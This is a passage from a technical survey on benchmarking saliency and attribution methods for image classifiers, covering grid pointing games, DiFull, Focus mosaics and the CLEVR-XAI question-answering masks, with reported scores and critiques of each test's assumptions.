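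Like object masks, these human records test whether a map is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the network. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with maps of where people looked in a picture to answer a question about it. Over 1,374 questions, the rank correlation was 0.136, where random maps would give zero. The low figure could mean that Grad-CAM described the network badly or that the network relied on different areas from people, and the human records cannot be used to tell which.

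Selvaraju and colleagues also trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using image-search pictures in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. An annotator asked to mark the evidence for "nurse" would more likely have chosen clothing or equipment, so Grad-CAM would have scored worse against that mask for correctly exposing the fault. After they balanced the training pictures by gender, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

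Tuning an explanation method to agree with object masks can also make it less accurate about what the network uses. *Playing the Network Backward* introduces an adjustable version of LRP and selects its settings in two ways for the same vision transformer. Settings chosen to match object outlines gave a mass fraction of 0.711, while settings chosen by deleting highly ranked pixels and measuring the class score gave 0.549. On the deletion test, where a lower score is better, the first settings scored 7.48 and the second 6.78. Deletion creates unnatural pictures, which can distort the test, but the direction of the result is plausible. The settings that matched the outlines best concentrated attribution on a few patches of the object, while broader settings also showed surroundings that the network had used.

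## Composite images built from single-label photographs

VOC and COCO have masks for several classes per picture, but their class lists are short, and testing an ImageNet classifier on them requires a new output layer. A composite image avoids both problems. If a tester tiles four photographs with different labels in a two-by-two grid, the result shows at least four objects, and the tester knows the exact borders of each one's cell, so nobody has to draw a mask. An ImageNet classifier already has an output for every class in the grid.

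Many of the photographs still contain unlabelled objects, but these now rarely cause errors because the mask is the whole cell. An unlabelled bicycle in the dog's cell causes an error only if another cell is labelled "bicycle". If the tester draws the classes at random from ImageNet's 1,000, an unlabelled object has about a 3 in 999 chance of matching one of the other three labels.

### The Grid Pointing Game

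Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021) introduced the test in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, where they compared the explanations built into their own type of network with standard attribution methods. They used three-by-three grids of small pictures. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, used two-by-two grids of ImageNet photographs:

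1. Run the network on each validation photograph separately, and keep those that it classifies with a confidence of at least 0.99.
2. Draw four of these photographs at random, all from different classes, and tile them at their normal size. The grid measures 448 by 448 pixels.
3. Run the network on the whole grid, and compute an attribution map for the class of a chosen cell.
4. Calculate the map's mass fraction, with that cell as the mask.

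Despite the test's name, its score does not use the location of the map's peak. A map that spreads its attribution evenly over a grid of $n$ by $n$ cells scores $1/n^2$, which is 0.25 for four cells. Since the cells cover the whole picture without overlapping, a map that stays the same for every class also averages $1/n^2$ over the classes in the grid, wherever it puts its attribution. Always highlighting the centre therefore does not raise the average score, unlike in the pointing game. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) tried a map weighted towards the centre, and it scored 0.250, the same as a random map.

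The confidence threshold is needed because a map can single out a cell only if the network recognises that cell's photograph when it is shown alone. Otherwise, as Böhle and colleagues point out, the score would be close to chance no matter how good the method is. Every method is tested on the same network and grids, so the selection favours none of them.

Using the whole cell as the mask also avoids the assumption, built into object masks, that the network's evidence lies on the object itself. If a network recognises a baseball bat from the hitter and the glove, that evidence is still inside the bat's cell, and a map that highlights it gets a full score. However, the test cannot distinguish attribution on the hitter from attribution on irrelevant grass in the same photograph.

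### When another cell supplies evidence

The scoring still assumes that nothing outside a cell raises the score of that cell's class. Rao and colleagues show a grid in which this fails, with dogs of different breeds in two opposite corners. The network classifies each photograph confidently on its own, but in the grid both dogs raise the score for one of the breeds, so the scoring penalizes a map that correctly highlights both.

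The confidence threshold cannot rule out evidence for one class in another class's photograph, because a softmax probability depends only on the differences between class scores. Suppose the first dog's photograph gets a raw score of 15 for its own breed, 10 for the other breed and 0 for everything else, and the second dog's photograph gets the same scores with the breeds reversed. Each dog's own breed then has a probability of 0.993, so both photographs pass. But a network that averages its evidence over the grid draws 40% of the first breed's score from the wrong dog, so a perfect map has a mass fraction of only 0.6.

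Results from whole datasets show a similar effect. In *DCBM*, Prasse, Knab and colleagues (2025) built models that classify images using visual "concepts", such as a type of beak. They then used grids of photographs to check whether Grad-CAM located each photograph's main concepts in its own cell. The average share in the correct cell was 0.65 on Places365, a dataset of scenes, and 0.34 on CUB, a dataset of bird species, which is not far above chance. They had expected a lower figure for CUB because different species have similar beaks, so a concept detector can correctly respond to a beak in any cell.

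### Disconnecting the cells

Rao and colleagues responded by changing the network so that other cells cannot influence the score. In their version of the test, called DiFull, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately. Each cell has its own classification head, which computes class scores from that cell's feature maps alone. Any attribution outside the cell is therefore an error, however similar the photographs are.

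DiFull gives testers part of the model ground truth. They know for certain that three cells contributed nothing to the output, but they don't know which pixels mattered in the fourth. Blacking out the three cells could not guarantee that they contributed nothing, because black areas can also affect the output.

DiPart only partly disconnects the cells. The convolutional layers process the whole grid, but each head uses only the positions centred over its own cell. Positions near a border still depend on part of the neighbouring photograph, so the guarantee is weaker than in DiFull, but the network is closer to an ordinary one. Methods scored similarly on DiFull and DiPart.

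In both versions, the bottom-right photograph has the same class as the top-left one. The head for the top-left cell cannot use the bottom-right photograph, so the correct region does not change. Repeating the class helps identify methods that highlight anything resembling the target class, whether or not the network used it.

Grad-CAM highlights both copies because its weight $\alpha_k$ for each feature map is an average over all $Z$ positions in the grid, connected or not. In a ResNet with class weights $w_k$, a disconnected head averages over only $Z/4$ positions, so its gradient is $4w_k/Z$ inside the cell and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weight is

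$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\left(\frac{Z}{4}\cdot\frac{4w_k}{Z} + \frac{3Z}{4}\cdot 0\right) = \frac{w_k}{Z}.$$

An ordinary head, connected to the whole grid, has a gradient of $w_k/Z$ at every position and so gives the same $\alpha_k$. Averaging the gradients discards the information about which cells are connected. Layer-CAM, a related method, keeps this information because it weights each position by its own gradient.

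### Scores with and without the connections

Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 attributions per method in each of the three settings, using the deep convolutional networks VGG19 and ResNet152. They had first proposed the tests in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), where they used the smaller VGG11 and ResNet18. The table shows the main pattern. Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.

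| Method | Ordinary grid, map computed at the input | Ordinary grid, map computed at the last convolutional layer | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, Input×Gradient | Near chance | High | Near perfect |
| LRP, main settings | High | High | Near perfect |
| Grad-CAM | Very poor | High | Lower than on the ordinary grid at the last layer |
| Occlusion | Lower than at the last layer | Higher than at the input | High |
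| RISE | Poor | Poor | Poor |

Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient score almost perfectly on DiFull because the gradient of a class score with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero, so the pixel gets no attribution. A method that multiplied these gradients by random numbers would pass too. Rao and colleagues therefore treat DiFull as a coarse check that any faithful method should pass, and passing it does not show that the attribution inside the cell is right. Failing it is more informative, whereas a low score on the ordinary grid is ambiguous, since several of the apparent failures they inspected there highlighted features in other cells that the network may have used.

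Because the correct cell can be in the same place in every grid, researchers can also average maps across the dataset. In one evaluation, they sorted the maps by score and averaged them within bands, from the best 2% to the worst 2%. On DiFull, RISE located the correct cell in about half of the grids and gave noisy maps for the rest, so a few hand-picked examples could have made it look either good or useless.

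### Comparing methods at the same layer

Normally, Grad-CAM starts from the last convolutional layer and explains only the final step of the network, while Integrated Gradients explains the whole network, back to the pixels. To compare them on equal terms, Rao and colleagues split the network at a chosen layer, treated everything before it as preprocessing and applied every method to the rest.

At the last layer, Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient localised about as well as Grad-CAM. At the input, Grad-CAM highlighted edges in all four cells of the VGG19 grids, and its median score was below the 0.25 expected by chance. Across seven convolutional networks, Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient improved steadily towards the last layer, while Grad-CAM localised poorly except near it.

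For ResNets, the methods agree at the last layer largely for algebraic reasons. Input×Gradient returns the contributions $\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k F^k_{ij}$, which add up to the class score apart from a constant. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero returns the same contributions, because the gradient is constant along the path, and Grad-CAM returns their positive part. The mass fraction counts only positive values, so all three methods must get the same score, provided the tester adds up the feature maps before discarding negative values. VGG19 has further nonlinear layers after its last convolutional layer, so its results are better evidence that the methods have similar explanatory power.

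Part of the gap at the input comes from fine-grained noise. When Rao and colleagues blurred the input-level maps for VGG19 with a Gaussian filter 257 pixels wide, Integrated Gradients scored higher than Grad-CAM did at the last layer, while still explaining the full network. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores also rose from 0.3 to 0.78, meaning that they tended more to do well on the same grids.

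An invented example shows why blurring can have such a large effect. Suppose the pixel values alternate between +3 and −1 in the correct cell, and between +2 and −2 in the other three. The mass fraction counts only positive values, so it is $3/(3+2+2+2) = 0.33$. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, which leaves about 1 in the correct cell and 0 elsewhere, and the mass fraction rises to nearly 1. The unblurred map already contained the information needed to pick out the correct cell, but the score excluded the negative values that would have cancelled the noise.

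Blurring did not consistently help Input×Gradient on networks with batch normalisation, which recentres the inputs to a layer around zero. Rao and colleagues suggest that this effectively randomises the signs of the contributions, so that blurring no longer separates useful attribution from noise. They got the same result with a version of VGG19 that uses batch normalisation.

How well such a wide filter works also depends on the layout of the grid. Each cell is 224 pixels across, narrower than the filter. The same blur would merge two small objects side by side in an ordinary photograph.

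LRP's high scores depend on a setting called $\gamma$, which gives extra weight to positive contributions. A $\gamma$ of 0 adds no extra weight, and negative contributions drop out as $\gamma$ approaches infinity. Rao and colleagues found poor localisation for values up to 0.01, especially at the input, and good localisation at all depths for 0.1 and above. They think suppressing negative contributions carries the signs found at the last layer back to the input, so the input map keeps the last layer's good localisation. The map then leaves out part of what the network computed.

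LRP can also give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. Rao and colleagues show that one can construct an equivalent network in which LRP gives high attribution to pixels that have no influence on the score. LRP's near-perfect result on DiFull therefore depends on how the network is implemented, unlike the result for Integrated Gradients.

### Mosaics with two target photographs

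*Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, 2021) proposed a different composite, a mosaic of two photographs of the target class and two from other classes, in random positions. The Focus score is the fraction of attribution mass that falls on the two target photographs, so chance is 0.5. It is not directly comparable with a grid score. A method that puts half of its attribution on the target photographs and spreads the rest evenly over the whole image scores 0.75 on Focus and 0.625 on a four-cell grid with one target.

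They checked the Focus score by replacing a trained network with a random one. With Grad-CAM and a network that distinguishes dogs from cats, the average Focus fell from 0.94 to 0.49. Randomising only the top layer of a network also lowered the average to about 0.5. Grad-CAM tended to score higher when the two target photographs were next to each other, particularly in the top row, so they randomised the layout.

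The table gives some of their average scores. The percentages are the networks' accuracies.

| Method | Dogs vs. Cats, ResNet-18 (98.8%) | ImageNet, ResNet-18 (60.7%) | ImageNet, AlexNet (36.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| LRP | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

Arias-Duart and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM and LRP are reliable and that Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad are close to random. The same-layer results weaken this conclusion, because Arias-Duart and colleagues ran Grad-CAM at the last layer and Integrated Gradients at the input. They also used LRP rules that keep only positive contributions, the type of setting that Rao and colleagues later found to favour localisation.

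Focus does not require the network to recognise each photograph confidently, so a low score may reflect the network's mistakes. Arias-Duart and colleagues therefore look for such mistakes in pairs of classes with low scores. In mosaics of peacocks and common iguanas, Grad-CAM's map for "peacock" sometimes highlighted a round scale on the iguana's jowl, which resembles the eyespots on a peacock's feathers. One such mosaic scored 0.49, while another in which the scale was hardly visible scored 0.82. In mosaics of classrooms and kindergartens, the network had difficulty finding evidence in classrooms without tables.

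The peacock example is persuasive because the resemblance is easy to see. But using Focus both to judge the explanation method and to find faults in the network is circular, because a low score can mean either that a good method has exposed features the classes share or that a bad method has missed the target. Even classes with unrelated names may share features that the network uses as evidence.

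### Negative attribution and reliability

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, extended Focus to negative attribution. They count positive attribution on the target photographs as true positive and on the others as false positive. Negative attribution is true negative on the other photographs and false negative on the target ones. Focus is then the precision, and the usual measures for classifiers follow, such as specificity:

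$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{true negative}}{\text{true negative} + \text{false positive}} .$$

One study tested explanation methods with VGG11 and ResNet50 on the 10,000 ImageNet mosaics that Arias-Duart and colleagues had built, ten for each class. No method did well on every measure. B-cos, a type of network with built-in explanations, had high precision but a specificity near zero, because it gives hardly any negative attribution.

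Low specificity is not necessarily a fault, because a sports car may be irrelevant to "tabby cat" rather than evidence against it. Suppose a map assigns 10 units of attribution to the target photographs, and +0.010 and −0.005 to the others. Its precision is 0.999, but its specificity is only 0.33, because specificity does not depend on how small the mistakes are compared with the correct attribution.

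Fresz and colleagues also tested whether the scores are reliable. They ranked the attribution methods on each mosaic and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and random rankings score around 0. For precision with ResNet50, alpha was 0.71 on ImageNet and 0.88 on mosaics of tabby cats and sports cars. For VGG11 it stayed below 0.6. Rankings based on ResNet50 are thus fairly stable from one mosaic to the next, but this does not show that they are valid, because a score that always favoured maps from the last layer would also produce stable rankings.

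They then made mosaics of Greater Swiss and Bernese mountain dogs, which look alike. Precision was much lower than for cats and cars. Some methods' scores had correlations close to 1 across these mosaics, which Fresz and colleagues interpreted as a possible joint failure. The methods may instead have been correctly showing evidence that the two breeds share. Separate heads like those in DiFull would help distinguish these two possibilities.

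### How the scoring rule affects recent results

Danese and colleagues used 500 four-cell grids for each of two networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16, to test WaFR, their perturbation-based method for very large images. These are some of the average mass fractions:

| Method | Share in the correct cell |
|---|---|
| Random map | 0.250 |
| RISE | 0.280 |
| LIME | 0.627 |
| Occlusion | 0.655 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.846 |
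| WaFR | 0.905 |

The mass fraction is a poor way to judge RISE, which scores only 0.280 here. RISE gives each pixel an average class score, which is normally positive even for irrelevant pixels. A share of 0.280 means that pixels in the correct cell average only 17% more than the rest, but they could still rank consistently higher. On photographs of industrial defects, RISE ranked a pixel on the defect above a nearby pixel off it 92.3% of the time, the best result of any method tested, but its share of attribution inside the defect's bounding box was 0.021, compared with 0.019 for a random map.

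WaFR may benefit from the layout of the composite images. It first divides the picture into a four-by-four grid of squares whose edges line up with the borders of the cells, so none of its regions covers parts of two photographs. Real objects do not line up with the grid in this way. The alignment cannot fully explain WaFR's results, because WaFR also had the highest mass fraction of the perturbation-based methods on two datasets of industrial defects.

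Integrated Gradients looks better when the score uses only the strongest pixels. In *Greedy PIG*, Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues (2023) counted a hit when most of the 15,000 highest attributions fell in the correct cell. Integrated Gradients scored 0.66 and their own adaptive version scored 0.83. Evenly scattered attributions would almost never put a majority in one cell, so the strongest values of Integrated Gradients carry information about location, even though its total positive attribution is nearly even across the grid in the tests by Rao and colleagues. Axiotis and colleagues used only 25 grids, or at most 100 combinations of a grid and a class, so the size of the difference is quite uncertain.

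Grids are now also used to test explanations of vision transformers, which Rao and colleagues left to future work. *DAVE* (2026) uses the Grid Pointing Game to compare its method for transformers with gradient methods and two transformer versions of LRP. Shared evidence is probably at least as serious a problem for transformers. In a standard vision transformer, every patch can exchange information with every other patch from the first layer onwards, so the grid cells can influence one another. Changing only how the final layer pools its evidence, as DiPart does, would not prevent this.

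### How far a grid resembles a photograph

A grid has hard borders and four unrelated scenes, unlike the pictures the network was trained on. Arias-Duart and colleagues reply that each cell is an unaltered photograph, so only the features along the borders should be unusual. This argument is reasonable for convolutional layers, which respond mainly to nearby pixels, and by the same reasoning grids are less artificial than pictures with blacked-out patches.

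Combining photographs affects the network's final step more than the earlier ones. If a photograph gets a raw score of 11.5 for its own class and 0 for the other 999, the probability of its class is 0.99. If the network averages its evidence over a grid of four such photographs, each of their classes gets a score of about 2.9. The softmax probability of each then falls to 1.7%, because the other 996 classes together outweigh the four. The network is no longer confident about any of the photographs, even though the tester selected them for its confidence. Explaining raw scores avoids most of this problem, since averaging divides every cell's contribution by the same number.

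A grid also removes the relations that make crowded photographs difficult, because its main objects never overlap, cast shadows on one another or appear together as part of a natural scene. Placing a rider and a horse in separate cells does not test whether a method can tell the rider's leg from the horse behind it. The task is also easy for coarse maps, which only have to highlight the right quarter of the picture. Fresz and colleagues add that a method could get a perfect score by highlighting a single pixel in the correct photograph. High grid scores are therefore weak evidence that a method can separate objects in ordinary scenes, although a method that cannot distinguish the cells is unlikely to do better in those scenes.

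DiFull also alters the network itself, so Grad-CAM's failure in this test does not show that its maps for an ordinary ResNet are wrong. In an unaltered ResNet, the head treats all positions alike, so the gradient is the same everywhere and averaging it loses nothing. The failure arises only when the head uses some positions and not others. Rao and colleagues point out that some networks do learn to rely on a fixed part of the picture, and Grad-CAM could mislead there.

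### Paired photographs with one label

A tester can also train the network to ignore part of the composite instead of cutting connections. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) did this in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to re-examine an earlier test that compares a method's maps for a trained network and a random one. If the maps look alike, the method supposedly does not depend on the network. Guided Backprop had failed this test. Yona and Greenfeld objected that both maps may highlight the same object for good reason when a picture contains a single prominent object.

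In one study, researchers divided ten ImageNet classes into two groups of five. One group included "espresso" and "banana", and the other included "baboon" and "payphone". Each composite paired a photograph from the first group with one from the second, in random positions, and its label was always the class from the first group. A ResNet18 fine-tuned on these pairs reached an accuracy of about 0.77, compared with about 0.2 for guessing among the five labels.

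In Yona and Greenfeld's example of an espresso beside a baboon, Gradient and Guided Backprop both highlighted only the espresso for the fine-tuned ResNet18. They highlighted both halves of the image for a random network and for the same ResNet18 before fine-tuning. So the maps did depend on the network when the task made different parts of the image relevant to different networks. Yona and Greenfeld present examples but no localisation scores, so the experiment does not show how often the methods succeed.

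The claim that the first-group photograph is the correct region depends on how the network was trained. Because the two photographs were chosen independently, the baboon gives no information about which first-group label is right, so the network gains nothing by using it. Still, an accuracy of 0.77 means that 23% of predictions are wrong. A network that mistook a cauliflower for ice cream would have used the wrong half of the image, and an accurate map of that prediction should highlight the cauliflower. Restricting the test to correct predictions would remove the clearest of these cases.

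The design also cannot test whether a map follows the target class from one object to another, since the network has no output for "baboon". That test requires a picture with more than one correct answer. Yona and Greenfeld came closer with handwritten digits, some with a rectangle or a circle added. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape, and in their examples both methods highlighted the object that the network was trained to name.

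## Rendered scenes in which a question selects the relevant objects

Yona and Greenfeld needed two networks to make different objects relevant in the same picture, but Arras and colleagues use one network and add a question. In visual question answering, a network receives a picture and a question and picks an answer from a fixed list. The relevant object is the sphere if the question is "What is the small yellow sphere made of?" and the cube if the question is about the cube beside it. Their dataset, CLEVR-XAI, has separate masks for each question, so a map that doesn't change with the question fails even if all its attribution falls on objects.

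The question can identify the relevant object even when the target class does not. If a scene contains a metal sphere and a metal cube, "What material is the sphere?" and "What material is the cube?" have the same target class, "metal", so only the question determines which object is relevant.

### Scenes and questions

The pictures come from the software behind *CLEVR*, an earlier dataset for testing how well networks reason about scenes. Each of the 10,000 scenes shows 3 to 10 solid objects on a plain grey surface. Each object is a large or small cube, sphere or cylinder, made of rubber or metal, in one of eight colours. Positions are random, and objects often stand close together or partly hide one another. Arras and colleagues rendered each scene a second time with the lights off and a different flat colour for each object to get exact outlines.

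The grey surface gives no clue to the answer, and the crowding makes it harder for a network to recognise a shape from the empty space around it. The masks leave out shadows, which is a weakness because a network could use a shadow to recognise a shape.

The 39,761 simple questions each ask for the shape, colour, size or material of one object. The 100,000 complex questions add spatial relations, comparisons, counting and the words "and" and "or". About 36% of the complex questions ask for an attribute, 24% ask for a count, 18% compare attributes, 13% ask whether something exists and 9% compare two counts.

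### From a program to a mask

Each question comes with a short program that computes its answer from a list of the objects in the scene. Most steps take a set of objects and return a smaller or related set, so the tester can record which objects each step returns. Arras and colleagues define five masks:

- **Single object** contains the one object that a simple question asks about.
- **Unique** contains every object that the program has to identify as the only one of its kind, such as the grey cube in "How many objects are left of the grey cube?"
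- **Unique first-non-empty** adds the first non-empty set of objects found when going backwards through the program from the answer. If the program has two branches, it may take one set from each.
- **Union** contains every object returned by any step except the initial one, which loads the whole scene.
- **All objects** contains everything in the scene, whatever the question.

The public description of *CLEVR-XAI* includes the question "Is there any other thing that has the same size as the shiny sphere?" It fits a scene that Arras and colleagues work through, in which "shiny" means metal:

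| Step of the program | What it returns |
|---|---|
| Load the scene | Every object |
| Keep the shiny things | A small brown sphere, a large purple cylinder and any other shiny objects |
| Keep the spheres | The brown sphere |
| Confirm that only one is left | The brown sphere |
| Find other things of the same size | A small grey cube, a small purple cylinder and a small cyan cube |
| Check whether there are any | "Yes" |

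The unique mask contains only the brown sphere. The unique first-non-empty mask adds the three other small objects, and the union mask also adds the large purple cylinder. The all-objects mask adds any other objects in the scene. The single-object mask does not apply because this is a complex question.

None of these masks is clearly correct. The unique mask leaves out every object that makes the answer "yes". The unique first-non-empty mask includes three such objects, although any one would be enough. The large purple cylinder matters only because a network might have to establish that it is not a sphere.

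Counting questions make it harder to choose a ground-truth mask. For "How many objects are left of the grey cube?", the unique mask omits the objects to be counted. If there are none, the unique first-non-empty mask also contains only the cube, although answering requires checking the empty space beside it. *CLEVR* also has questions that refer to no unique object, such as "How many objects are either small cylinders or red things?" About 10% of the complex questions have no unique mask.

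*CLEVR-X* (Salewski, Koepke and colleagues, 2022) uses the same kind of program to write explanations in words, but when one step only narrows the result of an earlier step, the explanation mentions only the narrower result. For the question about the shiny sphere, this rule would leave out the large purple cylinder, which the union mask includes. The written explanations can also state that no object matches a question, which a mask cannot show.

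### The experiment

Arras and colleagues tested the methods on a Relation Network, which is designed for questions about how objects relate. Four convolutional layers turn the picture into a coarse grid. The network then combines each pair of grid positions with an encoding of the question, adds up the results and chooses one of 28 answers. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones correctly, but its accuracy on question types that involve counting ranged from 72.2% to 93.0%.

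They explained the network's predicted answer and scored the explanation only if that answer was correct, because a network that answers wrongly may have used the wrong object. In one excluded case, the network was asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball and answered "brown", apparently because it had used a brown cylinder. Every method's map had a mass fraction of zero on the ball.

Among the complex questions, they also excluded those that involve counting (a third of the set) and existence questions with the answer "no". The results therefore do not cover the questions whose relevant objects are hardest to define.

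They compared ten attribution methods. The table gives the average mass fraction and rank accuracy, in that order, for seven of them. A large target covers more than 1,000 of the picture's 16,384 pixels.

| Method | Simple questions | Simple questions, large target | Complex questions, unique mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 / 0.72 | 0.91 / 0.73 | 0.82 / 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 / 0.53 | 0.80 / 0.65 | 0.67 / 0.49 |
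| SmoothGrad | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.80 / 0.58 | 0.49 / 0.33 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.65 / 0.50 |
| Gradient | 0.49 / 0.34 | 0.82 / 0.55 | 0.45 / 0.28 |
| Deconvolution | 0.18 / 0.21 | 0.42 / 0.37 | 0.17 / 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 / 0.17 | 0.29 / 0.55 | 0.15 / 0.22 |

LRP's maps clearly depend on the question. Judging by the average areas, a map spread evenly over all the objects would have a mass fraction of 1 on the all-objects mask but only about 0.16 on the single-object mask. The scores also depend on the network. When Arras and colleagues kept only answers with a probability above 0.99999, LRP's mass fraction rose from 0.85 to 0.90.

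### How the choice of mask changes the comparison

On complex questions, the gap between the two leading methods closed as the mask grew. The scores are mass fractions, and the average number of objects is calculated over all complex questions that have the mask.

| Mask | Average number of objects | LRP | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
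| Unique first-non-empty | 2.5 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Union | 4.8 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| All objects | 6.5 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.34 |

For a given map, the mass fraction cannot fall when the mask gets larger, so the rise within each column is partly automatic. The differences between the columns are more informative. LRP scores 0.15 higher than Integrated Gradients on the unique mask but only 0.04 higher on the union mask, and slightly lower on the mask of all objects. Arras and colleagues treat the gap on the narrower masks as an advantage of LRP, which is right if the network used only the unique objects. If it also used the objects it had to compare or rule out, some of the attribution Integrated Gradients put on them was correct.

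The methods otherwise rank in much the same order across the masks. The choice of mask therefore greatly affects how LRP compares with Integrated Gradients but has little effect on how it compares with Grad-CAM.

### Pooling colour channels

Arras and colleagues tried ten rules for combining a pixel's three channel values $R_1, R_2, R_3$. The sum of squares, $\sum_i R_i^2$, gave the best mass fraction, with negative values first set to zero for some methods. The largest absolute value, $\max_i |R_i|$, gave the best rank accuracy.

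Squaring the channel values can greatly raise the mass fraction without changing which pixels rank highest. Suppose a map gives each channel the value 1 on an object of 428 pixels, the average size of a target, and 0.2 on the other 15,956 pixels. Adding up the channels gives a mass fraction of 0.12, while adding up their squares gives 0.40.

The best versions of Gradient and SmoothGrad for this score also squared the gradient before pooling, so their mass fractions are computed from fourth powers of the gradient. Grad-CAM has only one value per position, so it needs no pooling and its values were never squared, which makes comparing its mass fraction with the others slightly unfair. Rank accuracy avoids this problem because squaring a map's final values doesn't change their order. Grad-CAM still has the lowest rank accuracy on simple questions, but it matches Gradient on large targets.

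### Settings chosen with the answers in view

Arras and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its score on the single-object masks, then reported the best result on the same questions. With nearly 40,000 questions, luck is unlikely to have affected the choice much. But someone explaining an ordinary photograph has no masks to use for finding the best settings.

The number of options also varied widely between methods. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, had five noise levels, four sample sizes, four formulas and ten pooling rules, or 800 combinations. Grad-CAM had three options, one for each layer at which it was computed. With the settings its inventors suggest, SmoothGrad's mass fraction would have been at least 0.10 lower, not much better than Gradient's.

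Integrated Gradients depended even more on tuning. Its mass fraction was only 0.27 with the usual black baseline, compared with 0.71 when the baseline was the dataset's average colour. Much of this gap comes from the formula, which multiplies each pixel's result by $x_i - x'_i$, the difference between the picture and the baseline. The average colour is a grey close to that of the background, so this factor is small there and background pixels get little attribution whatever the network does. The high score of Integrated Gradients on the all-objects mask is therefore partly due to the choice of baseline. No single baseline colour would have this effect in a photograph with a varied background.

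LRP's lead depends less on tuning. Its best setting matches an existing theoretical recommendation, and a simpler setting that uses one rule in every layer still had a mass fraction of 0.80. That simpler setting is equivalent to the plain version of the method that Zhang and colleagues tested in the pointing game. But both settings keep only positive contributions in the hidden layers, and Rao and colleagues found that suppressing negative contributions favours localisation. Another LRP rule, applied throughout the network, did very poorly.

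The settings chosen on simple questions also gave a similar ranking on complex ones. This check is useful but partial, because both sets of questions use the same network and the same 10,000 scenes.

### Why Grad-CAM did so badly

Grad-CAM was among the best methods on mosaics of photographs but came last here, partly because of its low resolution. Based on the layer sizes that Arras and colleagues give, the last convolutional layer has only 7 by 7 positions. When this grid is stretched to the size of the picture, each position covers about 330 pixels, more than the 189 pixels that a small target covers on average.

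Another reason is probably that the question enters the network only after the convolutional layers, so the feature maps $F^k$ in Grad-CAM's formula are the same for every question about a scene. Only the gradients change, and Grad-CAM averages each feature map's gradients over all positions. A question can therefore change the weights of the 24 feature maps, but it can't directly make one position count more than another. Grad-CAM can lose this information about which positions matter in an unmodified Relation Network, whereas Rao and colleagues had to disconnect parts of a network to produce the same effect.

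The Relation Network receives the question only in its last seven layers, so until then it processes a picture the same way for every question. This also weakens the contrast that Arras and colleagues draw with ImageNet classifiers, which process a picture the same way for every class until the final layer.

### Conflicts with earlier studies

The ranking contradicts several earlier tests. Gradient and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test that Yona and Greenfeld re-examined, while Guided Backprop and its combination with Grad-CAM failed it. On CLEVR-XAI, Guided Backprop and the combination did much better than Grad-CAM. Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than random in Remove and Retrain, a test that deletes the highest-scoring pixels and trains a new network on the altered pictures. Arras and colleagues suspect that both earlier tests are too far removed from the original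 network and its task.

A third study had concluded that LRP and Guided Backprop barely depend on a network's later layers. The Guided Backprop results are strong evidence against this for the Relation Network. The method put 72% of its attribution on objects and 58% on the target, so the target received about four fifths of the attribution on objects. Only the later layers receive the question, so a map that did not depend on them could not have highlighted the right object so often. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier finding may hold for much deeper networks, since theirs has only 12 layers.

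### Whether the network follows the program

Samek states the assumption behind the masks, that "we know exactly what the model has to look at", in *Benchmarking neural network explanations*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where he works. For simple questions this is well supported by the same reasoning as for the shapes on Waldo scenes. The objects' attributes are random, so a network that ignores the target has to guess, and even a guess between two materials is wrong half the time. At 98.2% accuracy, the network can therefore have ignored the target in at most about 3.6% of these questions.

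The network may still use other objects, for example by ruling them out to find the cyan sphere, and its training doesn't force it to follow the program's steps. On simple questions, 11% of LRP's attribution and 26% of Integrated Gradients' fell on objects other than the target. Scoring against the masks treats all of this as error, although some of it may correctly reflect what the network used.

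As a check, Arras and colleagues repeated the test using only colour questions, because an object's colour is visible only on the object itself. The scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02. They conclude that the network focuses on the target regardless of the question. But this evidence comes from the same attribution maps that the masks are meant to test, so it cannot independently confirm that the masks are correct.

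### Two networks with known strategies

Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026), in *GridVQA-X*, object that CLEVR-XAI leaves the network's reasoning unknown. Asked how many red squares are left of a blue circle, a network might use the relation or just count all the red squares. The researchers trained two networks of the same design, one for each strategy, on grids of flat coloured shapes. The relational network's training scenes also had red squares on the wrong side of the circle. In the shortcut network's scenes, every red square was on the correct side, so counting them all always gave the right answer.

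The shortcut network answered every question correctly on its own kind of scene but only 49% on the stricter scenes. On the stricter scenes, its accuracy was 8% for questions that described the objects by colour and shape and used two reference objects, but 100% for questions that involved no spatial relation. This is good evidence that it had learned the shortcut.

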